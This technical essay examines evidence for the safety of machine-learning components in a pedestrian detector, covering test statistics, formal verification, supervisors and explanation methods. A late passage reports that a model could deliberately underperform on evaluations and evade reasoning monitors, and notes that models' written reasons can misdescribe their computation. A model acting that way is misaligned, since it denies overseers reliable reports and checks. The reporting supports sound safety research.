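Few developers train a large network from scratch. The carmaker might buy a network that another company has trained on general photographs and continue training it on road images. The carmaker's own records then cover only the later training, and it may never see the other company's records of the earlier training.

Li and colleagues recommend naming the original network and the data used to train it. This is informative if the data are public, as with ImageNet, but the buyer of a commercial model depends on what the seller discloses.

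The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard documentation form for some of these sales. The code is voluntary and is meant for companies whose models can serve many purposes. Companies that sign it agree to document each model, keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and give buyers the parts meant for them. Most open-source models are exempt. A network that only recognises objects in photographs is probably too specialised to count as general-purpose, but a large model that handles both images and text is more likely to qualify.

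The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities or for buyers. Buyers learn the model's general architecture, approximate size, intended uses and required hardware. They also learn the broad types of data source and how the company processed the data. The form reserves other items for the authorities, who receive them only on request:

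- how the company trained the model, and why it chose that method
- how it selected and labelled the data
- the amount of data and their main characteristics, such as subject and region
- evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash

A safety assessor would want all four. Without the seller's hash, for example, the carmaker cannot confirm that the file it received is the model described in the documentation.

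The form has no field for test results or known limitations. A separate chapter of the code adds documentation duties for the most advanced models. Buyers may request further information they need to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The seller normally has 14 days to answer but can still protect its trade secrets.

The form's sample answer partly clarifies the phrase "the relevance of the different parameters", which also appears in Annex IV of the AI Act. The answer describes the training steps and the optimiser but does not explain any parameter, so the authorities may expect only a general account of the training.

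For a bought-in model, a safety standard needs its own clause:

> For every model or dataset from another organisation, the manufacturer shall record its name, version and hash, and list each record required by this standard that the supplier has not provided. For each missing record, the manufacturer shall state what additional evidence it has obtained and what remains unknown. The release test shall use only images recorded after the supplier finished training the model.

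The last sentence deals with a risk the carmaker cannot otherwise rule out. If the seller's unknown training data included the carmaker's test images, the network may do well on them because it has already seen them. Testing on new images avoids this problem, but the carmaker still won't know what the training data contained. If it included hardly any people in wheelchairs, for example, the carmaker will find out only if its own tests include enough of them.

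### A trace for unlit roads at night

The table follows the detector's requirement for unlit nights from the hazard to the car on the road. A real trace would put these entries in a single row, with a link to each document. All the figures are invented.

| Column | Entry | Reason for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to brake for a person in its path on an unlit road at night | The hazard analysis lists this event |
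| Requirement | At most 1 missed pedestrian per 1,000 encounters, at 95 per cent confidence | A calculation derives the limit from the acceptable rate of collisions |
| Data requirement | At least 2,000 training encounters in each of 12 combinations: dark, light or reflective clothing; wet or dry road; walking along or across it | In trials, misses stopped falling at about 1,500 encounters per combination |
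| Dataset version | Version 7.2, labelling rules version 3: 26,900 encounters; 11 combinations meet the minimum, but dark clothing on a wet road, walking across, has only 310 | None for the twelfth combination; the team released the dataset with an open deviation |
| Test result | Parameters version 7: 200 misses in 5,000 encounters, or 40 per 1,000. **Failed** | The test uses the requirement's definitions of an encounter and a miss |
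| Runtime monitor | When a light sensor detects an unlit road, the dashboard shows the warning and the recorder marks the frames | The failed test makes a warning compulsory |

DL-SPICE already covers most of this content, but in separate sections. Putting it in one row with reasons makes the weakness easy to find. The dataset lacks people in dark clothing crossing wet roads, and a certifier would ask whether this gap explains the misses.

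Suppose the test contained 420 such encounters and the detector missed 131 of them, almost a third. The missing images are a plausible cause, but they cannot explain every miss, because the detector also missed 69 people in the other 4,580 encounters, or 15 per 1,000. The carmaker had collected as many images of those combinations as its own rule required, so the reason in the third row is wrong or incomplete. The team has to revise the data requirement as well as collect the missing images.

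The monitor, a light sensor, does not lower the detector's integrity level. Morikawa and Matsubara describe a design in which a separate monitor detects dangerous situations and brings the system to a safe state. If that monitor is sufficiently independent, it can take over the learned component's integrity level, and engineers can treat the component as not safety-related. The light sensor cannot do this because it detects darkness but not a person the detector has missed.

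With these records, a certifier can inspect how the carmaker made the detector, repeat the test and see who accepted the incomplete dataset. The certifier still cannot tell why the network missed one woman in a dark coat. The developer has to run the comparison described in the developers' clause to find out whether dark clothing on a wet road makes the network miss people.

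## Using tests and proofs where the model cannot be read

A reviewer who reads the braking controller's code can confirm that the program applies the 1.2-second rule to every input, that no forgotten branch overrides it, and that a fallback takes over if a sensor fails. Nobody can confirm the equivalent for the detector by reading its parameters, so a standard has to ask for separate evidence on each point. Tests estimate how often the detector fails in ordinary use. Coverage measures are supposed to reveal behaviour that nobody has examined. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, and a runtime monitor can limit the harm when the detector is wrong. None of these gives the reason for a failure, which a reader of ordinary code can usually find.

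### Where a limit such as 1 in 1,000 comes from

A test needs an acceptance criterion, a result fixed in advance that decides whether the component passes. The carmaker can derive one from the hazard. Suppose it tolerates one collision caused by a missed pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving, and someone steps in front of an inattentive driver once every 10,000 hours (invented figures). The detector may then miss

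(1 / 10,000,000) / (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 1,000

of these people.

The calculation depends on how often the detector is needed. If such encounters were twice as frequent on unlit roads, the same target would require a limit of 1 in 2,000 there. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also recommends much lower error rates where the harm would be more severe. It describes choosing the target as a trade-off among the cost of collecting data, the remaining errors, and the cost of handling them elsewhere in the design.

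### How many encounters a pass requires

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is p. If encounters are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The example's requirement allows a detector at the limit to pass no more than 5 per cent of the time, so

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives n ≥ 2,994.2, so the carmaker needs 2,995 encounters without a miss in each lighting condition, or 11,980 across all four. Dividing 3 by the permitted miss rate gives a quick approximation.

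If the test plan allows one miss, the chance of exactly one has to be included:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This takes about 4,740 encounters per slice. The carmaker has to choose between the two plans before testing. If it starts with 2,995 encounters and extends the test to 4,740 only after seeing one miss, a detector at the limit passes 7.6 per cent of the time.

Even a good detector is likely to fail these tests. A detector that misses only 1 person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. Its chance of doing so in all four slices is about 1 in 400. A larger test that allows one miss raises the chance per slice to 31 per cent, and even larger tests that allow more misses raise it further. A standard should let the developer choose the size of the test, provided a detector with the maximum permitted miss rate has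 at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

Testing alone can't support the strictest integrity levels. To show that dangerous failures occur less than once in 100 million hours, the SIL 4 limit for continuous use, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours of testing without one. That is 34,000 years for a single machine, or 34 years for a thousand machines.

### When 3,000 encounters are worth fewer

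The calculation assumes that each encounter provides new information. The example counts encounters rather than video frames partly because successive frames add little new information. At 30 frames per second, 3,000 frames could come from 20 people filmed for five seconds each.

Encounters can resemble each other too. Suppose the carmaker films 10 people at each of about 300 places. Survey statisticians often divide the sample size by

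1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and r = 0.2 (an invented figure), the divisor is 2.8, so 2,995 encounters are worth about 1,070. A test without misses would then only support a limit of 2.8 per 1,000. The correction is rough for rare failures, and a test with no misses gives no information about r, because there are no misses to compare. It is safer for a clause to limit how many encounters may come from one place, one person or one drive.

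Reusing a test set causes a different problem. Suppose the detector misses three people, and the team adds similar images and retrains it until it finds all three. The new version may pass the old encounters without being any better at detecting other people. This can happen even though the team never trained on the test images, because it used their results to choose what to train on. An independent laboratory can prevent this problem by keeping the release test secret and replacing any encounters whose results it has shown to the developer.

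Even a test with thousands of independent encounters can give the wrong miss rate if its pedestrians differ from those on real roads. Suppose 10 per cent of real pedestrians on unlit roads wear dark clothing, and the detector misses 2 per cent of them and nobody else (invented figures). The true miss rate is 2 per 1,000, twice the limit, but the detector will pass a test of any size in which everyone wears a reflective jacket. The problem is serious for emergency braking because real encounters are rare and dangerous, so the laboratory has to stage most of them. The test report should state how often each type of clothing, movement and road surface occurs in the test and on real roads.

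### From code coverage to neuron coverage

A single photograph of an empty street runs nearly every line of the detector's program, so statement coverage gives little information about the detector. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022) note in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* that software standards can also require branch coverage or a stricter measure, depending on the integrity level. Branch coverage is hardly more informative, though. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. In code, this can be a single branch that the program runs millions of times per image, so one positive and one negative number anywhere in the network are enough to cover both sides.

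Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron, one of the small units of arithmetic that make up a network, counts as covered if at least one test input raises its output above a chosen threshold. If the tests cover 8,000 of the detector's 10,000 neurons (invented figures), coverage is 80 per cent. The measure is easy to compute and harder to satisfy than code coverage. But a neuron may respond to legs in one image and a lamp post in another, so it may not correspond to a case in the requirements the way a branch in the braking controller does.

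Experiments have not shown that higher neuron coverage makes tests better. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues altered images to increase coverage. The test sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers. The defects were errors that the researchers provoked by altering images, so the result may not apply exactly to pedestrians missed on a real road. Still, it is a good reason not to require a minimum neuron coverage, since that would give developers an incentive to produce unnatural images.

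Changing one part of an image at a time is a more direct way to look for unintended behaviour. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. They suggest "mutation tests", which alter backgrounds and other irrelevant details to expose such shortcuts. The carmaker could place images of the same 500 people in front of hedges, walls and advertising posters and compare the miss rates. This would probably have revealed the weakness at the bus shelters. Mutation tests only cover the changes somebody tries, so they can't replace the reviewer's search for code that nobody asked for. But a drafter can at least require them for every background common in the operational design domain.

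### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Unlike a test, which checks an individual input, a proof can cover infinitely many. To verify a neural network, engineers specify an input region and a condition that every output from that region must meet. A verification tool then searches the region for an input that breaks the condition. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

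The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to issue its turn advisories. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. A network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

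Guy Katz and colleagues set out ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One is that the score for "clear of conflict" never exceeds 1,500 if the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Another is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. A third requires a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

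A tiny network with one input illustrates how the proof works. Its output is

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

and the property is that y never exceeds 1.5 for any x between 0 and 2. A tool could first bound each term separately. The first term is at most 2 and the second at least 0, so y is at most 2. This is true but doesn't prove the property. The tool then splits the region at x = 1. Below 1, the second term is zero and y = x, which is at most 1. Above 1, y = x − (x − 1), which is always 1. The property therefore holds everywhere in the region.

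Each neuron of this kind is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification tools are useful because good bounds let them rule out most combinations without examining each one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how current tools performed on 186 problems, which check four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. In the original work, some of these problems took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with less than two minutes allowed for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 47.

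For these properties, the proof replaces the part of a code review that checks whether a rule holds for every input, and nobody has to understand the network. The reviewer still has to judge whether the properties are the right ones, because a network could satisfy all ten and give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers.

### Larger networks and narrower claims

The table gives results from the 2026 competition for the winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

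| Network | Claim in each problem | Proved | Disproved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | The advisory obeys a stated rule | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | The label stays the same after small changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector, for images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
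| Two very small vision transformers | The label stays the same after tiny pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | The sign stays the same after pixel changes of five sizes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers | The label stays the same after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The VGG16 result shows that tools can now prove some properties of very large networks, which qualifies the National Academies' statement that formal methods don't scale to large, deep ones. The difficulty also depends on the type of network and the size of the input region. The traffic sign classifiers have fewer than 2 million parameters, yet no tool proved any claim about them, and the best tool found counterexamples to most of the claims.

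The input changes that a proof covers can be very small. In the indoor benchmark, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a car's camera is likely to move on a rough road. Developers can train networks to tolerate larger changes, but this lowers their accuracy. One classifier in the competition, trained to tolerate pixel changes of 2/255 of the full range, labelled 84 per cent of normal test images correctly and was provably robust on 66 per cent. Another of the same design, trained for changes of 8/255, labelled 57 per cent correctly and was provably robust on 35 per cent.

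An assessor can't assume the tools' verdicts are correct either. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT may have had a better method, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The results don't settle whether ACT was right, because the competition accepts a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the designers of this benchmark had removed most problems with known counterexamples.

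A clause that accepts proofs should require a second, independently written tool to confirm them. The tools should first solve a set of artificial problems with known answers, such as the 100 in the competition. The proof has to apply to the converted parameter file in the car, because rounding during conversion can change a result close to the limit. Unresolved problems should count as unproved.

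None of this solves the main difficulty with the pedestrian detector. An engineer can write "the other aircraft is straight ahead" as a range of distances and angles because those are the network's inputs. But the detector's inputs are pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. The National Academies raise the same problem about specifying that an image contains a car.

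The benchmark for object detectors avoids the problem by starting from a particular image. For the imaginary car, a proof of this kind would show that if the detector marks the woman in one photograph, it also marks her after any sufficiently small change to the pixels. A thousand of these proofs would cover only small changes to a thousand photographs, and not the same woman seen from behind.

Requiring proofs is more useful for properties that engineers can write down. The carmaker could prove that the detector never outputs a box outside the image. It could also prove that the hand-written controller always brakes if the detector has marked someone in four of the last five frames and the time to collision is below 1.2 seconds. Tests then have to supply evidence about whether the detector marks people in the first place.

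### Putting a readable supervisor around the detector

If nobody can prove that the detector finds pedestrians, a simpler part of the system may be able to control the hazard. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists two ways to do this. A detection mechanism can switch the system to another channel when something seems wrong, or a supervision function can keep the system's behaviour within safe limits, which engineers often call a safety envelope.

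Suppose the carmaker adds a hand-written supervisor that uses radar and ignores the network. It brakes for any object in the car's path when the distance falls to

d = v² / 2a

where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration under full braking. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is about 12 metres. The normal controller would brake at 1.2 seconds, or 16.7 metres, so the detector gets the first chance to react. A reviewer can read this rule in a minute, and existing software clauses apply to it in full.

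On a wet road, the deceleration might be only 4 m/s², which increases the stopping distance to 24 metres. A supervisor designed for dry roads will brake too late in the rain, while one that always uses the wet-road distance will brake 7 metres before the normal controller would, whatever the object is.

Metal drain covers and overhead signs also reflect radar. If the car passes two such objects per kilometre (an invented figure), it passes 200,000 of them in 100,000 kilometres. The supervisor could mistake at most one of these for an obstacle and still meet the example's limit of one unnecessary braking event over that distance. The engineers can make the supervisor ignore weak reflections, but a child may reflect radar weakly too.

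On unlit streets, the example's detector misses 40 people per 1,000, so the supervisor would also have to catch at least 97.5 per cent of those people to meet the limit of 1 per 1,000. If it caught 90 per cent, the whole system would still miss 4 per 1,000. The developer must measure this figure on people the detector missed, because a supervisor that finds 97.5 per cent of all pedestrians may find a much smaller share of those, for example if heavy rain affects both sensors. The most convincing test runs the detector and supervisor together on the 2,995 encounters.

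### Monitors that look for doubt

Other monitors are designed to flag unreliable answers from the detector. The simplest uses the detector's own score. The National Academies want such scores to be calibrated, so that about 90 per cent of the image regions with a score of 0.9 really contain a person. Calibration helps on average, but a calibrated detector can still give an individual a very wrong score. Mohseni and colleagues note that the scores of deep networks don't fully represent uncertainty and can't guarantee that a monitor will predict a failure. If the detector gives a man in a dark coat a score of 0.02, a monitor that uses only this score can't distinguish him from empty road.

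A novelty detector compares each input with the network's training data. However, a network tends to learn only the features it needs for its task. If every training image showed a dry road, the network did not need to distinguish wet roads from dry ones, so the detector may not flag a wet road as new. Engineers can test a detector by leaving one type of object, such as electric scooters, out of training and checking whether the detector flags it. The National Academies point out that the resulting error rate is valid only if the omitted objects resemble future surprises, which nobody can check before release.

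A monitor for the operational design domain has a better-defined task, because the domain's boundary is written down. A light sensor can measure darkness directly, but recognising fog may need a second learned component with errors of its own. Developers must set the monitor to detect nearly every departure from the domain without raising too many false alarms.

The right setting depends on what happens after an alarm. Full braking on a clear road can cause a crash, so that response needs a very low false alarm rate. Far more false alarms are acceptable if the car only slows down a little or turns up its headlights, which also gives it time for a better look. For each monitor, a clause should therefore specify the response, the maximum share of missed cases and the maximum false alarm rate. Both limits are needed because, as with the detector itself, either would be easy to meet without the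 other.

### Whether a supervisor makes transparency unnecessary

Some engineers would draw the convenient conclusion that a standard need not require a network to be transparent if a simple, fully reviewed supervisor keeps the system safe.

This is largely right for some machines, such as a robot arm with a network that chooses which parcel to pick up. A laser scanner cuts the power whenever anyone comes within 2 metres, and stopping is always safe. The network can choose the wrong parcel without injuring anybody, so the assessor should concentrate on the scanner, the wiring and the stopping distance.

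Emergency braking is different because the network detects the hazard itself. A readable radar rule can't reliably find pedestrians and ignore everything else, so the carmaker can't leave the network out of the safety function. The network must therefore meet part of the safety requirement, and the carmaker needs evidence that it does. The supervisor can reduce that part. For example, if it reliably catches large, close objects, the network's tests can concentrate on the people the radar misses.

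The protection that even a reliable supervisor gives depends on how often it has to act. Suppose, using invented figures, that it fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the detector makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours, both fail together about once in a million hours. If a retrained detector makes such an error every 10 hours, both fail together about once in 10,000 hours, even though the supervisor is unchanged. The assessor therefore needs the detector's error rate and a log of every time the supervisor acted. A standard could reasonably drop a demand to explain individual outputs where an independent supervisor is relied on to meet the whole requirement, but it should keep the demands for test results, version records and logs.

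## Deciding when an explanation of the model counts as evidence

Since a supervisor can't fully replace the pedestrian detector, a carmaker may submit the detector's test results along with explanations of how it works. The assessor then has to decide what each explanation proves.

Suppose the detector misses a man in a dark coat on an unlit road. It marks a person when its score reaches 0.5, and it gave him only 0.2. The carmaker stages the scene again with a dummy, varies the light and the coat, and gets these scores (all invented):

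| | Light coat | Dark coat |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unlit night | 0.6 | 0.2 |

### Six ways to explain one miss

Grad-CAM is a widely used method for producing a saliency map, or heat map. It calculates how strongly the "person" score responds to each region of one of the network's last layers. If the map for the man highlighted his legs, an engineer would learn where the network was sensitive, but not what about the legs mattered.

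SHAP, the best-known way to produce a ranked list of features, divides the change in score among them. It starts from a reference case, here the light coat by day, and introduces the features in every possible order. Night lowers the score by 0.3 if it comes first and by 0.6 if the coat is already dark, so its share is the average, 0.45. The dark coat lowers the score by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.4 if it is already night, so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to the whole drop of 0.7. The list ranks night first, which is correct by SHAP's rules, but it doesn't show that neither night nor the dark coat alone would have caused a miss.

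A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, the detector would have marked the man if he had worn a light coat, because the score would have been 0.6. It would also have marked him in daylight. Neither counterfactual is enough to determine what the carmaker should fix.

In a causal graph, arrows point from causes to effects. Here they would lead from the unlit road and the dark coat to low contrast, and from low contrast to the low score, the missing mark and the failure to brake. Engineers can draw the graph themselves or have a program infer it from data, but either way an arrow may be wrong or missing.

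Some newer driving models also produce a written reason for each decision, such as "keep speed because the road is clear". The detector can't do this, since it outputs only boxes and scores.

Researchers can also look inside a network for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable. They might find one pattern for legs and another for tree trunks, and show that the tree-trunk pattern was stronger when the network processed the man.

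### Matching the explanation to the clause

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, 2026) starts from what safety documents require, whereas developers often choose an explanation method because it is popular. The paper derives 19 criteria from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the AMLAS guidance, and assigns them to seven stages of a safety project, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents.

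For example, they used the causal chain in ISO/PAS 8800 to derive the criterion that an explanation must contain a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. They then scored six classes of method against every criterion. A method gets 2 points if its type of output inherently contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it can't. SHAP gets 0 for the directed path, however accurate it is, because its output is a ranked list, which contains no such path. A counterfactual gets 1 because it gives one path at a time. A structural causal model, which is a causal graph with equations for predicting the effect of a change, gets 2.

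| Method | Criteria satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasoning | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

At each stage, they compare the better of the two causal methods with the best of the other four:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / highest possible score

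Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8. The structural causal model scores 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual, scores 3, a gap of 62.5 per cent of the maximum. Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30 per cent. Incident investigation and data management also meet this threshold, with gaps of 50 per cent each. Causal methods have no advantage at the other four stages. For monitoring a car on the road, for instance, the causal model ties with written reasoning at 4 points out of 6.

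These verdicts stay the same if any single score changes by one step, but they depend heavily on what "cause" means. Priyadershi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, which distinguishes observing that two things occur together from knowing what would happen if someone changed one of them. An engineer could read the same clauses as requiring only a well-reasoned account, and the researchers accept that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also did the scoring themselves, though they plan to have outside raters repeat it and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest.

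The scores also don't measure whether an explanation is true. A causal graph with every arrow wrong would still get 2 points for containing a directed path.

### What the causal model found in 1,996 driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on an NVIDIA model that turns camera images into a planned path and a short written reason. They altered the images in 1,996 clips of real driving in seven ways, at several strengths, which gave 79,840 results, including those for the unaltered clips. Because they made the changes themselves, they knew the cause of each disturbance.

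The causal model linked only three of the seven changes (brightness, darkness and noise) to deviations in the planned path. With a looser statistical threshold it also linked fog, but it never linked rain, motion blur or a partly covered sensor. A plain comparison of altered and unaltered clips showed an effect for all seven.

The researchers class this comparison as correlational and recommend it for screening, which seems too modest. They altered the clips themselves, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense, so the difference is good evidence of cause and effect. Their six methods don't include a controlled experiment, although it is often the simplest way to measure how a condition affects a model. The developers' clause for the imaginary car relies on the same idea when it compares people with and without large boxes.

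Working backwards from a failure to its cause was much harder. In one case, brightening the images shifted the model's planned path by 32 metres as it approached a stop signal at low speed. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model identified a later symptom. The written reason did not change, but the researchers had chosen the case partly because of this. Across all such silent failures they examined, SHAP placed the real change among its top five features 52.9 per cent of the time. Inferring the change from its later effects gave the right answer in 30.4 per cent of cases, compared with 30.8 per cent for always guessing the most common change.

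The test covers one model and one dataset, so other causal models may do better. An assessor can still use the 19 criteria to reject an unsuitable type of explanation, such as a heat map offered as proof of how a hazard develops. Even a suitable type needs separate evidence that the explanation is correct.

### Checking that a heat map depends on the model

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that clear information can be inaccurate or incomplete. This warning applies especially to heat maps, because people readily believe a map that highlights what they would have looked at themselves. Clause 8.3 therefore recommends considering whether an explanation is correct, complete and reproducible, as well as whether its reader can understand it.

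*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that are still a useful minimum. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a map of what the network learned should change completely. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

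Grad-CAM and simple gradient maps passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without training. With such a method, the carmaker could produce a convincing outline of a woman crossing the road even if its detector couldn't recognise people.

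Later work makes the verdicts on individual methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test results depend on the images. Guided Backpropagation passes its modified tests, which use pictures of several objects where only one determines the right answer. A standard should therefore require the test on the developer's own model instead of listing approved methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both 2018 tests to the type of model in the imaginary car.

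### Checking that it highlights the right places

A map can depend on the parameters and still highlight the wrong regions. The usual check is a deletion test, which removes parts of the image in order of their importance on the map and records how quickly the model's score falls. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the most important parts first.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a clear pass on 200 images of hands, with a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for a random order. But random order is a weak baseline. The hand matters more than the background in almost any such image, so a map that covered the whole hand would probably beat it too. The carmaker's map should have to beat one that highlights everything inside the detector's own box.

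The result also depends on how the tester removes the parts. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven methods on a network that classifies breast scans. The table gives deletion scores for three of these methods and for a random order.

| Order of removal | Black patches | Network ignores the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
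| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method does much better than a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. This is probably because black patches look like nothing in the training data and disturb the network wherever they are. When the network leaves the patches out of its calculations, all three methods clearly beat the random order. A developer who is free to choose the test procedure can therefore pick the one that gives the result they want. The network was right on only 57 per cent of its test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues caution that their ranking of methods may not hold for stronger models.

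*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures of fidelity that aren't equivalent. One checks whether the features' shares add up to the change in score. SHAP explanations can't fail this check, because SHAP guarantees that the shares add up. In the dark coat example, 0.45 and 0.25 add up to 0.7, but so do 0.1 and 0.6, so passing the check doesn't show that the individual shares are right.

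Deletion tests also work badly for the cases that matter most in a safety investigation. The missed man's score was already 0.2, so removing parts of the image can't lower it much. In *PhaseWin* (2026), every method did worse when explaining a correct answer that the model had failed to give. On one model, the most faithful method had an insertion score of only 0.27. For a missed pedestrian, it is more informative to find a change that gets him detected and then try it on other people.

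### What researchers can learn from the inside of a network

Tests of internal features can be more direct, because researchers can alter a feature and watch the output. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this with a language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became Sacramento. This is strong evidence about how the model reached its answer. But they report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

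Lee and colleagues list "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families of evidence for a safety case, but also describe the internal mechanisms of large networks as not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms. That description is fair for whole models but too sweeping for individual answers such as the one about Dallas.

Suppose researchers find a feature in the pedestrian detector that responds to wheelchairs. When they switch it off, the detector misses 60 of 200 wheelchair users, up from 2 (invented figures). The feature clearly helps detect wheelchair users, but a safety argument would also need to show that nothing else in the network can suppress the detection, for example when the wheelchair is in front of a poster. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs of neurons that might interact, and the effect of each pair may vary from image to image. The Bureau of Indian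 Standards edition makes the similar point that unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate an explanation of only the middle layers.

Internal evidence can show that a model is unsafe much more easily than it can show that a model is safe. If researchers show that a detector relies on zebra crossings to recognise people, that finding alone may be enough to stop a release. But if they look for such shortcuts and find none, the model may still have one. A standard can therefore require developers to report every dangerous feature they find, and still not accept a report that lists none as proof of safety.

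The Bureau of Indian Standards edition mentions another use. Engineers may be able to extract a rule from a model and program it conventionally. The assessor can then review the program itself, as with a distilled decision tree that replaces the network.

### Reasons that a model writes for itself

A model's written reason for a decision is another output of the model and may not describe the calculation behind the decision, though it is tempting as evidence because reading it takes no special training. Lindsey and colleagues found that their model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

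The NVIDIA driving model has a similar weakness. In the quarter of altered cases where the planned path deviated most, the written output, which states the car's action and the reason for it, changed in only 48.4 per cent.

Developers of general AI systems also monitor their models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that this has become harder. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its written reasoning contains, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways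 to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

Future model designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped architecture, which runs data through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning monitorable.

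Suspicious reasoning from a model is a good reason to investigate the system, but harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that the system is safe. That evidence becomes weaker as models get better at controlling what they write.

### York's argument for interpretability

AMLAS leaves its interpretability branch undeveloped, but *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) had already proposed a template that could fill it. The template's top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer supports this claim by showing that the method, the context (time, setting and audience) and the format are right. The method must provide the type of explanation that the claim needs and be faithful enough to the model.

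The table applies the template to the explanations that the carmaker's engineers use after a failed test. The figures are invented.

| Part of the argument | Answer for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Right type | Changes to the scene that turn a miss into a detection |
| Fidelity | New encounters confirm at least 9 in 10 of the predicted effects |
| Right time | Before the carmaker releases the version |
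| Right setting | A test track where staff can stage the scene again |
| Right audience | The engineers who specify the training images |
| Right format | Pairs of images with the score under each |

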